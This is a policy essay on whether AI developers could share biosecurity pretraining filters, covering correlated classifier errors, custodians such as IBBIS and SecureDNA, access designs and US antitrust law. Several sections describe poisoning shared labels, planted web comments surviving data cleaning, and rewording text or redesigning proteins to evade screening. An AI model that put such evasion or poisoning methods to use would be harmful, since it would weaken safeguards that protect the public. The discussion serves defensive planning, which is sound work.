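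Probability gives a reason to expect varied labels to help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a rare group that makes up a fraction p of a population. A random sample of n examples contains no members of the group with probability (1 − p)^n, and such a sample gives a classifier no evidence about the group. Suppose that one in a thousand hazardous papers is of a particular kind, and that five developers each label 1,000 hazardous papers chosen at random. Each developer has a 37% chance of finding no paper of that kind, and there is a 90% chance that at least one of the five finds none. If they pool their 5,000 papers, the chance that the pool contains none is 0.7%.

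Real collections aren't random samples, though. Five developers that all started with WMDP's papers would gain little from merging their collections. A pool would benefit most from contributors who had looked in different places, such as older engineering journals or papers in Russian and Chinese.

The evidence that filters transfer between datasets is encouraging but limited. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier largely on scientific papers that other people had labelled, then used it successfully on web pages. Rathi and Radford trained their medical classifiers on about three parts academic text to one part web pages. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged text that was flagged correctly and has a maximum of 1. Their document classifier scored 0.92 on the same mixture and 0.94 on web pages alone. This test was fairly easy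 because the training data included pages from the same web collection.

*RedSage* (2026), which describes a language model for cybersecurity, provides a much larger example. The team trained a topic classifier on 9.27 million samples that another group had labelled, then used it to pick out about 125 million documents from a web collection of 17.2 trillion tokens. The team wanted to collect security text, though. A classifier that misses half of the relevant text can be good enough for that purpose but would be nearly useless as a hazard filter.

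Borrowed classifiers can also transfer badly. Two free quality classifiers did poorly on Reflection's own pages. Other languages are a bigger gap. Casper and colleagues list filtering across languages as an open problem, and published tests of a hazard filter on a language it wasn't trained on are hard to find. A pool that included Chinese or French developers would have to run that test before promising them any benefit.

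Attackers would plausibly seek out the model with the weakest filter, but this is an assumption. They also need a capable model, and may not know which one has the weakest filter, since developers rarely publish the details. Filtering does vary between developers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection removed sexual content and unneeded personal data from Beam's pretraining text, but put off detection tailored to individual harms until future training. If attackers do seek out the weakest filter, the pool's value depends heavily on who joins, because improving four developers' filters does little if a fifth releases an equally capable model with none.

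### Five developers and one document

Suppose five developers each have a filter that misses 5% of hazardous documents. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five filters catch a given hazardous document is 0.95^5, or 77%, so there is a 23% chance that at least one model trains on it. If the developers share one filter of the same quality, that chance is 5%.

Each of the five models trains on about 50 of 1,000 hazardous documents, whether the filters are shared or separate. With a shared filter, all five models train on the same 50. Separate filters let through different documents for each model, about 226 in total, and almost none reaches all five. An attacker who can question all five models is therefore better off when the filters are separate.

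Harmless documents follow the same pattern. Suppose each of five filters wrongly removes 1% of 100 million harmless documents. With separate filters, about 4.9 million documents are missing from at least one model, but practically none is missing from all five. A scientist who finds that one model lacks information about a vaccine method can try another. With a shared filter, all five models lose the same million documents, so switching models would not help the scientist.

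Real filters fall between these extremes. Suppose that 3% of hazardous documents are so hard to recognise that every filter misses them, and that each filter's remaining misses are independent. The middle column of the table shows the result.

| Outcome for a given hazardous document | Separate filters, independent misses | Separate filters, some misses in common | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|---|
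| At least one model trains on it | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| All five models train on it | About 1 in 3 million | 3% | 5% |
| Average number of models that train on it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first row also shows that a shared filter could be worse than the separate ones and still protect better against an attacker who can choose any model. It could miss up to 23% of hazardous documents if the separate filters' misses were independent, but only up to 13% in the middle case. The more mistakes the separate filters already share, the less protection improves when one filter of the same quality replaces them.

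### Why separate filters share mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to label data or write training examples, and different language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed with each other more, even when they came from different companies.

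A filter only decides whether to keep or remove a document, so two filters that are both wrong about a document make the same mistake. The important measure is how often they are wrong about the same documents. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors, where 1 would mean the errors moved together perfectly.

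Some of that correlation may exist because certain questions were hard for all the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the analyst considers normal, given factors such as how hard the questions are. Similarly, two hazard filters might both miss a paper because the same language model labelled their data, or because the paper never mentions its dangerous use. Using different labelling models would help only in the first case.

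### What research on monoculture adds

"Algorithmic monoculture" is when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can make decisions worse overall even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker's own. In their model, employers compete to hire from the same candidates, and independent judgements bring more information to the market as a whole.

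That result doesn't carry over directly to filters, because any number of developers can train on the same document, while only one employer can hire a given candidate. One developer's choice therefore leaves the others' options unchanged. The more relevant concern is that all developers using a pooled filter would share its errors.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether classifiers trained on shared data fail the same people, using data about loans, employment and health insurance. It compared classifiers trained on the same people's records with classifiers each trained on different records from the same source. Sharing the records generally made the classifiers fail the same people more often, though not in every test, and the difference shrank as the datasets grew. The classifiers' individual error rates were almost the same in both arrangements,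 so a developer that checked only its own filter's recall would not notice that the filter missed the same hazardous documents as other developers' filters.

Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues found that image classifiers built from a common base model shared fewer failures than classifiers trained from scratch. Developers that start from the same free language model won't necessarily make the same mistakes.

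*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends monoculture against several common objections. Hedden and Raghavan point out that it is unrealistic to assume separate systems make independent errors, and that a single system can combine many different judgements. In their hiring simulations, employers did best when they all used the average of many separate estimates. They did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worse still when they all used the same individual estimate.

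A pool could combine classifiers in a similar way by removing a document when most of them flag it. If the five filters in the example voted and their errors were independent, they would miss only about 0.1% of hazardous documents and remove only about one harmless document in 100,000. If all five missed the same 3% of hazardous documents, the combined filter would still miss about 3%. Voting also costs more, because someone has to build and run five classifiers. Hedden and Raghavan have similar doubts about whether combining algorithms is practical.

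The objection they find most compelling is that monoculture discourages exploration. In another simulation, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had the better record so far. They failed to discover the better option more often when everyone shared the same records than when separate groups kept their own. Similarly, if every developer adopted the first filter that tested well, they could end up with little evidence on alternatives such as token filtering. A pool could avoid this by paying for experiments with other designs.

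### Mistaken and malicious labels

The reliability of a shared dataset depends on its contributors. A careless contributor could mislabel papers in an unfamiliar field. A malicious one could mark dangerous papers as harmless so that every filter trained on the dataset would keep them, or mark useful papers as hazardous to weaken competitors' models.

A targeted attack could be hard to notice. Suppose a pool has 10,000 labelled hazardous papers, 50 of them about one technique, and a contributor changes the labels on those 50. Only 0.5% of the hazardous papers would have the wrong label, so the filter's overall recall might barely change, but it could stop catching papers about that technique. Rathi and Radford tested random errors, which are spread across all subjects, so their results are a poor guide to this kind of attack.

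Ordinary data cleaning might not catch false labels. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether planted web comments would survive developers' cleaning of training text. More than a quarter of the pages with such comments passed the first set of rules. The study didn't involve expert labels, and a pool with a few known contributors would be much harder to attack than the open web. But cleaning tools remove badly written or repetitive text, so they could miss a real paper with a false label.

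The pool's operators could record who supplied each label and have someone from another organisation check it. They could also train the classifier with and without each contributor's labels, then investigate any subject where the results changed sharply. These checks would also catch honest mistakes, which are probably more common than sabotage.

The pool would also need a test set from people who hadn't helped to build the filter. Glarou and Jaggi used one classifier both to choose which medical documents to remove and to sort some of their test documents. They also tested on separate medical papers and exam questions, which protects against any blind spots in the classifier. If a pool took its test documents from its own labelled collection, a false label would corrupt both the filter and the test.

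If filters were separate, a bad contribution would harm only one developer. But a small developer working alone may have nobody to check its labels, so its mistakes could last longer. With a pooled filter, one correction can fix an error for everyone's future models.

### Where legitimate biology ends

Even honest and careful experts disagree about what is dangerous. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025), 18 experienced reviewers each assessed up to four real student projects. One team had modified a fungus to kill cockroaches more effectively, using methods that someone might adapt to make other pathogens more harmful. Eight to eleven reviewers assessed each project, and for some projects their ratings covered four of the five possible risk levels. The reviewers also estimated what share of current synthetic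 biology research could be misused to cause serious harm, and their answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

These results probably exaggerate how often experts would disagree about pretraining documents. Greene and colleagues chose projects that were worrying enough to need review, while most web pages are obviously harmless. The reviewers also worked alone, whereas real review committees discuss their decisions. The disagreement still matters, though, because developers most need expert help with borderline papers. There appear to be no published figures on how often experts agree when labelling documents for a hazard filter.

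A pool could leave disagreements between reviewers unresolved by keeping each reviewer's rating and reasons instead of a single label. A company building a laboratory assistant might remove only papers that at least four out of five reviewers considered hazardous, while the developer of an open-weight model might be more cautious and remove those that worried at least two. Both could use the same expert reviews without having to agree on a definition of legitimate biology.

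A common guide could also reduce disagreements that arise only because reviewers understand the question differently. The *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a web tool for scientists, is a possible model. Biosecurity experts wrote its yes-or-no questions about how research could be misused, and gave each an explanation and examples from published work. It is meant to make researchers think about their own projects, so a labelling guide would need more precise questions. The custodian would still need a way to settle the remaining disputes.

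### Shared labels, separate classifiers

As a compromise, developers could share labels but train their own classifiers. Each could then adapt its classifier to its own data, and a document reworded to get past one classifier wouldn't necessarily get past the others.

The classifiers would still share many blind spots. Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors that come from chance during training from those that come from gaps in the data. Training several classifiers on the same labels can reduce the first kind, because one classifier may catch a document that another misses by chance. It can't reliably fix the second, because if the shared labels include nothing about a technique, all the classifiers may miss it. The compromise also gives several companies copies of the pool's most sensitive material, so thieves have more places to steal it from.

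A safer version would have the custodian keep the labels, train several classifiers on different parts of them and offer hosted scoring. Cohen and colleagues point out that two classifiers trained on separate halves of a dataset can be less likely to fail on the same case than two copies of one trained on all of it. But that helps only if somebody combines their results, and a developer that used only one would have a filter trained on half the data.

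The custodian could also send experts the documents on which the classifiers disagreed, which would probably be a better use of their time than labelling randomly chosen documents. This wouldn't uncover hazardous papers that every classifier had missed, so experts would also need to search the scientific literature without relying on the pool's classifiers.

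## Who could hold the shared data and classifiers, and how would access work?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls pretraining filters "easy to share" and says that no developer benefits from having bioweapon protocols in its training data. Classifiers and labelled hazard data are easy to copy, which is also why a pool would have to be careful about who gets them.

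An independent non-profit looks like the best custodian for a filter built on published biology. The most practical way to give developers access today is to send the classifier to those that pass a security check. A hosted classifier could score trillions of tokens, but few companies would want to show their training data to an outsider. A sealed copy of the classifier might avoid that problem, though nobody appears to have published a test at that scale. Cryptographic matching already works for DNA orders, but it can only recognise text that somebody has identified as hazardous.

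### The case for a custodian

Suppose five developers each keep a copy of the same labelled data, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one copy leaks is almost 10%. A custodian with the only copy would be safer even if it were four times as likely to leak as any one developer. These numbers are invented, and the argument holds only if the custodian keeps the data to itself, because sending a copy to every developer would result in six copies instead of five.

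A custodian would also see every request for access. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers shipped fragments that together were enough to make the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, because none could tell that others were supplying the rest. Without a custodian, someone could collect labelled documents in the same way, by asking several holders for a small part each.

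Small developers would benefit from being able to apply to a single custodian, especially if they have no ties to the large companies. The custodian would also know whom to notify when it corrected a label.

One objection to a pool is that it would attract thieves, since it would hold more than any single developer does. Baum and colleagues' system, SecureDNA, reduces a similar risk by splitting a secret key among five servers, so that a thief would have to break into three of them at about the same time. Splitting would help much less with a collection of documents, because experts have to read and label them, whereas nobody needs to read a key.

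A custodian could also fail. If its servers went down, developers that relied on hosted scoring would have to wait, though a delay of a few days before a training run is usually tolerable. Bankruptcy or a loss of funding would be worse, because the labels would go out of date and another organization would have to take over the collection. A mistake in the shared filter would affect every developer that used it.

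Large members might gain too much control. A company that paid most of the bills could push for rules that suited its own products or delay a competitor's application. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* argues that access rules for data should be enforced by a neutral body that is neither hostile to the people it oversees nor made up of their funders. The paper is about scientists and their funding agencies, but its reasoning also counts against letting the biggest AI companies decide which rivals get a filter.

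Central control can also be slow. According to the same paper, committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and their decisions are hard to appeal. A developer that has booked thousands of chips can't wait that long. The paper recommends guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, which a custodian could adopt. Technical updates can be quicker. SecureDNA, for example, can rebuild its entire hazard database in three days.

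### Four possible holders

The table compares three kinds of custodian with having none. The entries are judgements, because nobody has run a pool of this kind.

| Holder | Expertise | Security | Trust of rivals | Reach across borders | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Strong on AI | Used to handling company secrets | Good among members, weaker outside | Limited by its membership | Large companies can easily afford it |
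| Government institute | Best access to weapons experts | Can hold classified material | Depends on politics | Poor with rival countries | Public money, which may not last |
| Independent non-profit | Good on published science | Would need to build it up | Probably the best | Good, especially from a neutral country | Uncertain without an endowment |
| No centre | Spread across many groups | Uneven, but each theft yields less | No need to trust one body | Each holder decides | Each holder pays its own costs |

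The Frontier Model Forum could probably start soonest, because it already has legal and technical arrangements for exchanging sensitive information and hopes to host safety tools. But all six of its members are American companies, and outsiders would depend on their competitors for access.

A government institute would be the natural holder of anything classified, and the federal data office that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose could store it. For unclassified material, a government's advantages are smaller and the problem of trust remains. Hersman notes that the US government and AI companies have no established channel for exchanging information about biological risks, so setting up a shared pool would require creating one.

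SecureDNA is the best evidence that a non-profit could work across borders. A Swiss foundation provides the screening service for free, and its developers include researchers at MIT, Tsinghua University and BGI Research, a Chinese genomics institute. They tested it on orders from suppliers in the US, Europe and China. An AI pool would be more politically sensitive, but SecureDNA shows that American and Chinese researchers can build a shared screening system for biological hazards.

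Funding would be a bigger problem for an AI pool than for SecureDNA, whose servers cost an estimated $15,000 to $30,000 a year to run. A pool would have to keep paying experts to label new papers, and hosted scoring would need a lot of chips. A non-profit would also need weapons expertise from governments.

Without a custodian, each group controls access to its own material. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle biosecurity tasks, makes two example pairs public and restricts access to the full set of 107 evaluations, according to its data statement. This is simple for one dataset, but a developer that wanted ten would need ten agreements, each with different rules.

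Another option is to publish only what is safe for anyone to have. *BioFirewall* (2026), a tool for checking AI agents' biological designs, comes with hazard data that contains scores, numerical vectors and gene names but no biological sequences. This works because the data describes hazards at the level of gene function, family or species group. A text classifier learns from the wording of documents, so its training data is much harder to make harmless.

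### How a non-profit already guards hazardous data

The Paraphrase Project, led by Microsoft, provides a working example of a non-profit custodian. DNA suppliers check orders by comparing them with sequences known to be dangerous. The project used AI to redesign proteins such as the poison ricin so that they looked different but might still work. Thousands of the redesigned sequences got past the checks, according to Microsoft's page on the project's *Science* paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The researchers then worked confidentially with suppliers and biosecurity groups to improve the screening tools before publishing.

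The full data could have helped someone evade screening, so the team placed it with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement:

- Researchers apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.
- The data and code fall into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
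- Approved users sign an agreement suited to what they will receive, including a promise not to disclose it.
- IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS has to stop.

Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. This is a good model for a pool, because a custodian with an endowment depends less on its largest donor's continued goodwill.

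The arrangement was still in use in July 2026, when *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026) directed readers to IBBIS for the sensitive data from a follow-up study. There appear to be no public figures on how many people have applied, how long approval takes or whether anyone has broken the terms.

An AI pool would be harder to run. IBBIS serves researchers who need data for a particular study, whereas a developer might want regular updates for a large team working on a commercial product. Once a user has downloaded the data, the custodian has little beyond the contract to protect it.

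*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes a stricter method, called a trusted research environment, for the most dangerous biological data. Approved users send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a risk check can leave. England's OpenSAFELY service does this with health records. A developer could use such a service to train a classifier on labelled hazard data, or to measure its own filter's recall, without receiving the documents.

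According to the paper, nobody has shown that these environments work for large AI training runs. That probably wouldn't matter much here, because hazard classifiers are small. Restrictions on exporting the finished classifier could be a bigger problem. The paper proposes barring users from exporting models trained on highly hazardous data, partly because attackers can sometimes extract training text from a model. Under that rule, a developer would have to both train and run the classifier on the custodian's machines.

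### What each way of giving access reveals

Under any design, a developer that runs a filter learns which documents to remove, and many of those will be public web pages. The custodian would therefore have to vet its users even if the classifier stayed secret.

| Access | What the custodian learns | What the developer learns, besides which documents to remove | Could it handle trillions of tokens? |
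|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | Nothing about the corpus | The whole classifier | Yes |
| Hosted scoring | All the text it scores | Scores, which could be used to imitate the classifier | Yes, with enough chips |
| Sealed copy | Nothing about the text, if the design works | Scores, and the classifier if someone breaks the seal | Probably, but untested |
| Cryptographic matching | How much text the developer checked and which entries matched | Little else | Yes for known passages, probably not for a classifier |

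### Sending out the classifier

If the custodian sends developers the classifier's weights, their corpora stay private. Scale isn't a problem, because developers already run filters on their own chips. But the custodian loses control of the classifier and can't take it back if a developer is careless or changes owners.

Vetting would therefore have to cover a company's security as well as its intentions. SecureDNA offers a partial model. A scientist who needs controlled DNA can get a digital certificate from a biosafety officer, whose authority comes from a higher body, and the system then lets the order through. But few small AI companies have an equivalent of a biosafety officer, so the custodian would have to do most of the checking itself.

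The custodian could give each developer a slightly different version of the data or classifier, so that it could trace a leaked copy. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* suggests putting hidden identifiers in biological data, but warns that it is hard to make them survive editing. Someone who stole a classifier might also be able to erase its identifier by training it further.

Not every classifier needs the same protection. Carter and Butchello (2026) apply this idea to AI tools for biologists in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a summary of their proposal, says access should depend on how risky a tool is. A pool could apply the same rule by sending vetted developers the classifier it had trained on published papers and keeping any it had trained on more sensitive material.

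### Hosted scoring and the secret corpus

Hosted scoring would require a developer to upload a manageable amount of text. At about four characters per token, the 13.7 trillion tokens used for Reflection's Beam come to roughly 55 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection could carry in half a day. Running the *Deep Ignorance* filter on that corpus would take about 72,000 chip-hours, or three days on 1,000 chips. At the prices in AISI's protein study, this would cost around $280,000, which the custodian could recover through fees.

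The serious obstacle is that the developer would have to show its training data to an outsider. Companies spend a lot of money working out which data to use and in what proportions, and a competitor that saw the corpus could copy the result. Commercial secrecy is one reason the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines keep some training data private. A server that received several companies' data would also attract thieves with no interest in weapons.

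A corpus may also contain material that the developer isn't legally allowed to pass on, such as licensed books, customers' documents or personal information. If the custodian kept copies or detailed logs, people suing the developer over copyright might ask a court for them. The custodian could promise to delete everything after scoring it, but the developer couldn't easily check that it had.

Sending only the documents that a blocklist flags would satisfy a company that mainly wanted to protect its code or licensed novels. It would protect a company building a model for drug research much less, because the flagged documents would include the specialist biology it most wanted to keep secret.

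SecureDNA's developers seem to have cared most about keeping customers' orders secret, because they wanted suppliers to adopt the system. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2026) bases this impression on discussions with the team. The developers considered the secrecy of the hazard list less important, partly because most of the hazards are already public. A filter pool would probably face similar pressure to put its users' privacy first.

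Hosted scoring also protects the classifier less well than it seems to. Custodians usually prevent copying by limiting queries, but an honest developer may need scores for hundreds of millions of documents. That is far more than the number of examples O'Brien and colleagues used to train their classifier, so a dishonest developer with the same query limit could probably train a good imitation. Returning only "keep" or "remove" would reveal less, but the developer would still get a label for every document.

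The custodian could still update the classifier for everyone at once and cut off a user that broke the rules. It could also sign a record of which version of the classifier had checked which data, as SecureDNA does for DNA orders, so that a developer could later show an auditor that it had used the filter.

### A sealed copy

A sealed copy of the classifier would run on the developer's own machines, but the developer could not see inside it. This relies on confidential computing, in which special hardware protects a program from everyone else who uses the machine, including its administrators. The custodian would encrypt the classifier and release the key only after the hardware had proved that it was running the approved software. The developer could then get scores for its text without showing the text to the custodian.

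This method could in principle handle trillions of tokens because the work stays on the developer's chips. It would also solve the main problem with hosted scoring. But the developer physically controls the machine and can spend as long as it likes attacking it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* says that using this method to give sensitive research data lasting protection is an unsolved problem that "may be very difficult or impossible" to solve. The paper also warns that the hardware is expensive, complicated to use and not widely available to academics.

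A classifier may be easier to protect than research data, since the user never needs to look at it. The seal would also only need to make theft difficult. It wouldn't need to force anyone to filter, because a developer that didn't want to could leave the program switched off. Even a perfect seal wouldn't stop a developer from imitating the classifier, because the developer would still receive a score for every document.

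### Matching without seeing the data

SecureDNA comes closest to an arrangement in which neither side sees the other's data. Companies that make DNA to order use it to check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus or toxin. The customer's order may be a trade secret, and the full hazard list would help someone design an order to avoid detection. Baum and colleagues describe how the system compares the two:

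1. Scientists cut each controlled sequence into short overlapping windows, for example letters 1 to 42, then 2 to 43, and so on. They add variants with a few letters changed that would probably still work, and delete any window that also occurs in a known harmless sequence.
2. When an order arrives, the DNA maker's computer cuts it up in the same way and disguises each window with a random number.
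3. A group of keyservers scrambles the disguised windows with a secret key. The DNA maker removes its disguise and is left with a code for each window, which it couldn't have produced alone.
4. The DNA maker sends these codes to a database containing only the codes of hazardous windows. The database reports any that match.

The scrambling needs a secret key because the windows are so short that someone could otherwise scramble possible sequences one by one and look for matches. The keyservers prevent this by limiting how many windows a client can submit. No single server holds the whole key, but any three of the five can apply it together.

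If everyone follows the rules, the keyservers get no information about the order. The database gets the order's length, any matches and possibly whether the order shares windows with others. The DNA maker learns only whether there is a match. In a test on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders, the system missed none of the controlled sequences and raised 30 false alarms, about one in 5,000 orders.

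SecureDNA splits its key among several servers, but the rest of the system still has to be secure. Sherman and colleagues found that the keyservers and the database couldn't tell which client had connected. An attacker who tricked an honest DNA maker into connecting to a corrupted server could impersonate the maker and get around the query limits. SecureDNA fixed the flaw in its next version. Users still have to trust the SecureDNA Foundation, which issues the system's root certificates and releases its software.

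Neither processing time nor cost would rule this method out for a training corpus. SecureDNA can check about four trillion letters a year. If each token in Beam's corpus took as much work as one letter of DNA, the existing servers would need about three and a half years, and adding servers would shorten that. Baum and colleagues report that a customer checking 40 million letters pays 61 cents for cloud computing. At that rate, the developer's share would be about $210,000.

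### Why prose is harder to match

The analogy with DNA fails because the same dangerous instructions can be written in completely different words or translated into another language. A virus has to keep much of its sequence to work, so an exact match on a short stretch of that sequence can identify it.

The Paraphrase Project shows that even DNA screening tools can miss redesigned proteins. Wittmann and colleagues cut redesigned proteins into fragments and tested four updated screening tools on them. The tools detected fewer fragments as the redesigns became less similar to the originals, and one flagged almost none once less than about 30% of the sequence matched. Current design tools can rarely produce proteins that different. Text filters lack this protection, because any good language model can rewrite a paragraph in seconds without changing its meaning.

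SecureDNA also depends on finding windows that occur only in hazardous sequences. Most short phrases in a dangerous paper also appear in harmless papers, and many of the rest are unique only because of the author's wording. The danger often comes from combining several ordinary steps. SecureDNA also starts from official lists of controlled pathogens, which have no equivalent for prose.

SecureDNA can add a new threat to its list and catch it in the next order, but updating a pretraining filter doesn't change models already trained on the newly flagged documents. SecureDNA also limits queries to protect its list, and those limits would be hard to enforce for a developer that needed to check trillions of tokens.

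Cryptographers can also run a classifier on encrypted text, which would let the system assess new wording, but encryption makes the classifier much slower. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83% as much computing as training the model, so if encryption made it 120 times slower, filtering would take about as much computing as training. Encryption usually slows neural networks by more than that, and there appear to be no published tests of this method on a pretraining corpus.

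Private matching could still do the smaller job of finding copies of known hazardous web pages. The custodian could run its classifier on public web pages, store codes for passages from the hazardous ones, and let developers check their data against those codes. At SecureDNA's current capacity, checking ten passages from each of the 410 million documents in *Deep Ignorance* would take about nine hours, if each passage took as much work as one letter of DNA. This wouldn't require the developer to reveal the rest of its corpus or the custodian to give away its classifier. But the method would miss anything the custodian hadn't already seen, including licensed journals and new papers, so developers would still need a classifier for those.

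## Would antitrust law stand in the way?

Antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, probably wouldn't stop AI developers from sharing a hazard filter. The legal risk would be much higher if the developers agreed that everyone had to use the same filter, or if they kept competitors from joining. There appear to be no court decisions or agency opinions about sharing filters this way, so this assessment is based on general rules and older cases from other industries.

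The question became more pressing in September 2026, when the leaders of several frontier developers publicly supported slowing AI development together and four of their customers sued. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would be central both to a slowdown and to sharing a filter. Their lawyers are likely to be cautious about any new joint project while the case continues, even though agreeing to share a filter is very different from agreeing to slow down.

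### How US law treats agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to filter its data doesn't violate the law, even if its competitors later do the same.

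Courts condemn some agreements without asking about their effects or the companies' motives. The main examples are agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition. Whoever sues must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can then show that it also helped competition, perhaps by letting them create something none of them could have made alone. Even then, they can lose if they could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

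Companies can't defend an agreement that restrains competition on safety grounds alone. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from competing on price before a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because, under the rule of reason, courts assess whether an agreement helps or harms competition, not whether competition itself is good for the public.

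Safety can still count as part of a product's quality. Members of a filter pool could argue that sharing costs lets each of them offer a safer model sooner, which gives customers more choice. They would probably fail if they argued that they had to agree not to offer models that know more biology because customers prefer those models.

Antitrust penalties are heavy enough to deter even a company that expects to win. A successful private plaintiff can recover three times the harm, and can collect the whole amount from any one of the companies involved. If a pool caused $10 million of harm, a small developer could in principle have to pay $30 million and have no right to make the larger members contribute.

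A government's participation wouldn't by itself protect the companies either. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that oil companies weren't immune merely because federal officials had known about their scheme and tacitly approved it. A government institute could label documents for a pool or test the pool's classifier, but the companies' own agreement would still have to be lawful.

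### Exchanging the filter

Sharing a classifier or labelled data between developers is the easiest part of a pool to defend under antitrust law. The material is technical and has nothing to do with prices. Each company still decides what models to build, when to release them and what to charge. A small developer that can't afford its own filter may also become a stronger competitor if it can borrow one.

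Cyber security provides the closest precedent. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from properly sharing information about cyber threats. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and unlikely to help companies coordinate prices. Later that year, the department told the company CyberPoint that it did not plan to challenge its proposed platform, through which businesses would share details of attacks and ways to stop them.

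Unlike a description of a computer virus, a pretraining filter changes what a company sells, because it changes what the model knows. A plaintiff could argue that sharing a filter makes several products worse for biologists at once. But if each developer can choose whether to use the filter and where to set the threshold, any loss of quality comes from that developer's own decision. *Deep Ignorance* also found no visible loss of performance on subjects outside biology, so most customers would struggle to show that they had lost anything.

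Sharing could reduce competition to build better filters, because developers might not bother to improve on the pool if they all relied on it. This is a reason to let members keep doing their own research and sell or give away the results, but it is a weak reason to ban the exchange. Few developers have published any work on hazard filters, so there is little existing competition to lose.

Members would still need to avoid side agreements. If they agreed on what to pay biologists to label documents, for example, they would be fixing wages, which courts can condemn as readily as fixing prices. The custodian could largely avoid this problem by hiring the experts itself.

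### Revealing training plans

Using a shared filter can reveal more about a company than it intends. If a developer asks for scores on two trillion tokens of chemistry papers and needs them by March, anyone who sees the request can guess that the developer plans to release a model for chemists, and roughly when. A competitor that learns this might delay or cancel its own chemistry model, which would reduce competition even though the two companies never discussed their plans.

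Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. They worry most when the information is about current or future plans, when companies wouldn't normally disclose it, and when a few companies dominate the market. All three conditions could apply to exchanges about frontier developers' training data. Old, general information is much safer to share. For example, a company could tell the pool that a classifier often misses papers translated from Russian without saying how many Russian papers it plans to use.

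A custodian can keep the members' requests separate, so no developer learns what another is filtering. US agencies once gave clear guidance on a similar arrangement. Their 1996 guidelines for health care generally allowed competitors to join surveys of prices and costs if a third party ran the survey and the data were more than three months old. Each published figure also had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter. Lawyers applied these rules well beyond health care, but the agencies withdrew them in 2023.

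Lawyers now have less guidance. A panel of antitrust experts at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, discussed this in July in the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). The panel includes former senior officials. One member said that many lawyers had relied on the health care rules for nearly three decades, and another said that the law had become "murkier" since the rules were withdrawn. A third wanted the agencies to clarify how they view companies that share data through the same outside supplier. A custodian offering hosted scoring would be a supplier of this kind.

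Part of this concern comes from software that recommends prices. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used competing landlords' private data to suggest rents to them. The case shows that sending information through a third party doesn't make an exchange lawful. A hazard score is much less worrying than a recommended rent, because it isn't advice on how to compete. The custodian would still have to make sure it returned only the scores and revealed nothing about other members' data.

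A sealed copy of the classifier, or one that each developer runs on its own machines, would reduce this risk further, because the custodian would never see the text. Developers therefore have both legal and commercial reasons to keep their training data private.

### Requiring everyone to use one filter

The legal position changes if the members promise one another to use the shared filter, because they would then be agreeing on a feature of their competing products. A company might want to keep more virology in its model because vaccine researchers would pay for it, but it would have given up its freedom to do so. Those researchers couldn't switch to a competitor either, because every member would have removed the same papers.

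Such an agreement wouldn't necessarily be illegal. Industries often set common safety standards, and courts generally judge them under the rule of reason. The companies might argue that customers can't see what a model learned in pretraining, and that a common standard lets them trust the model. But that defence can fail if the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition. A plaintiff could argue that a shared test and a public label would have done so, while leaving each developer free to choose its own filter.

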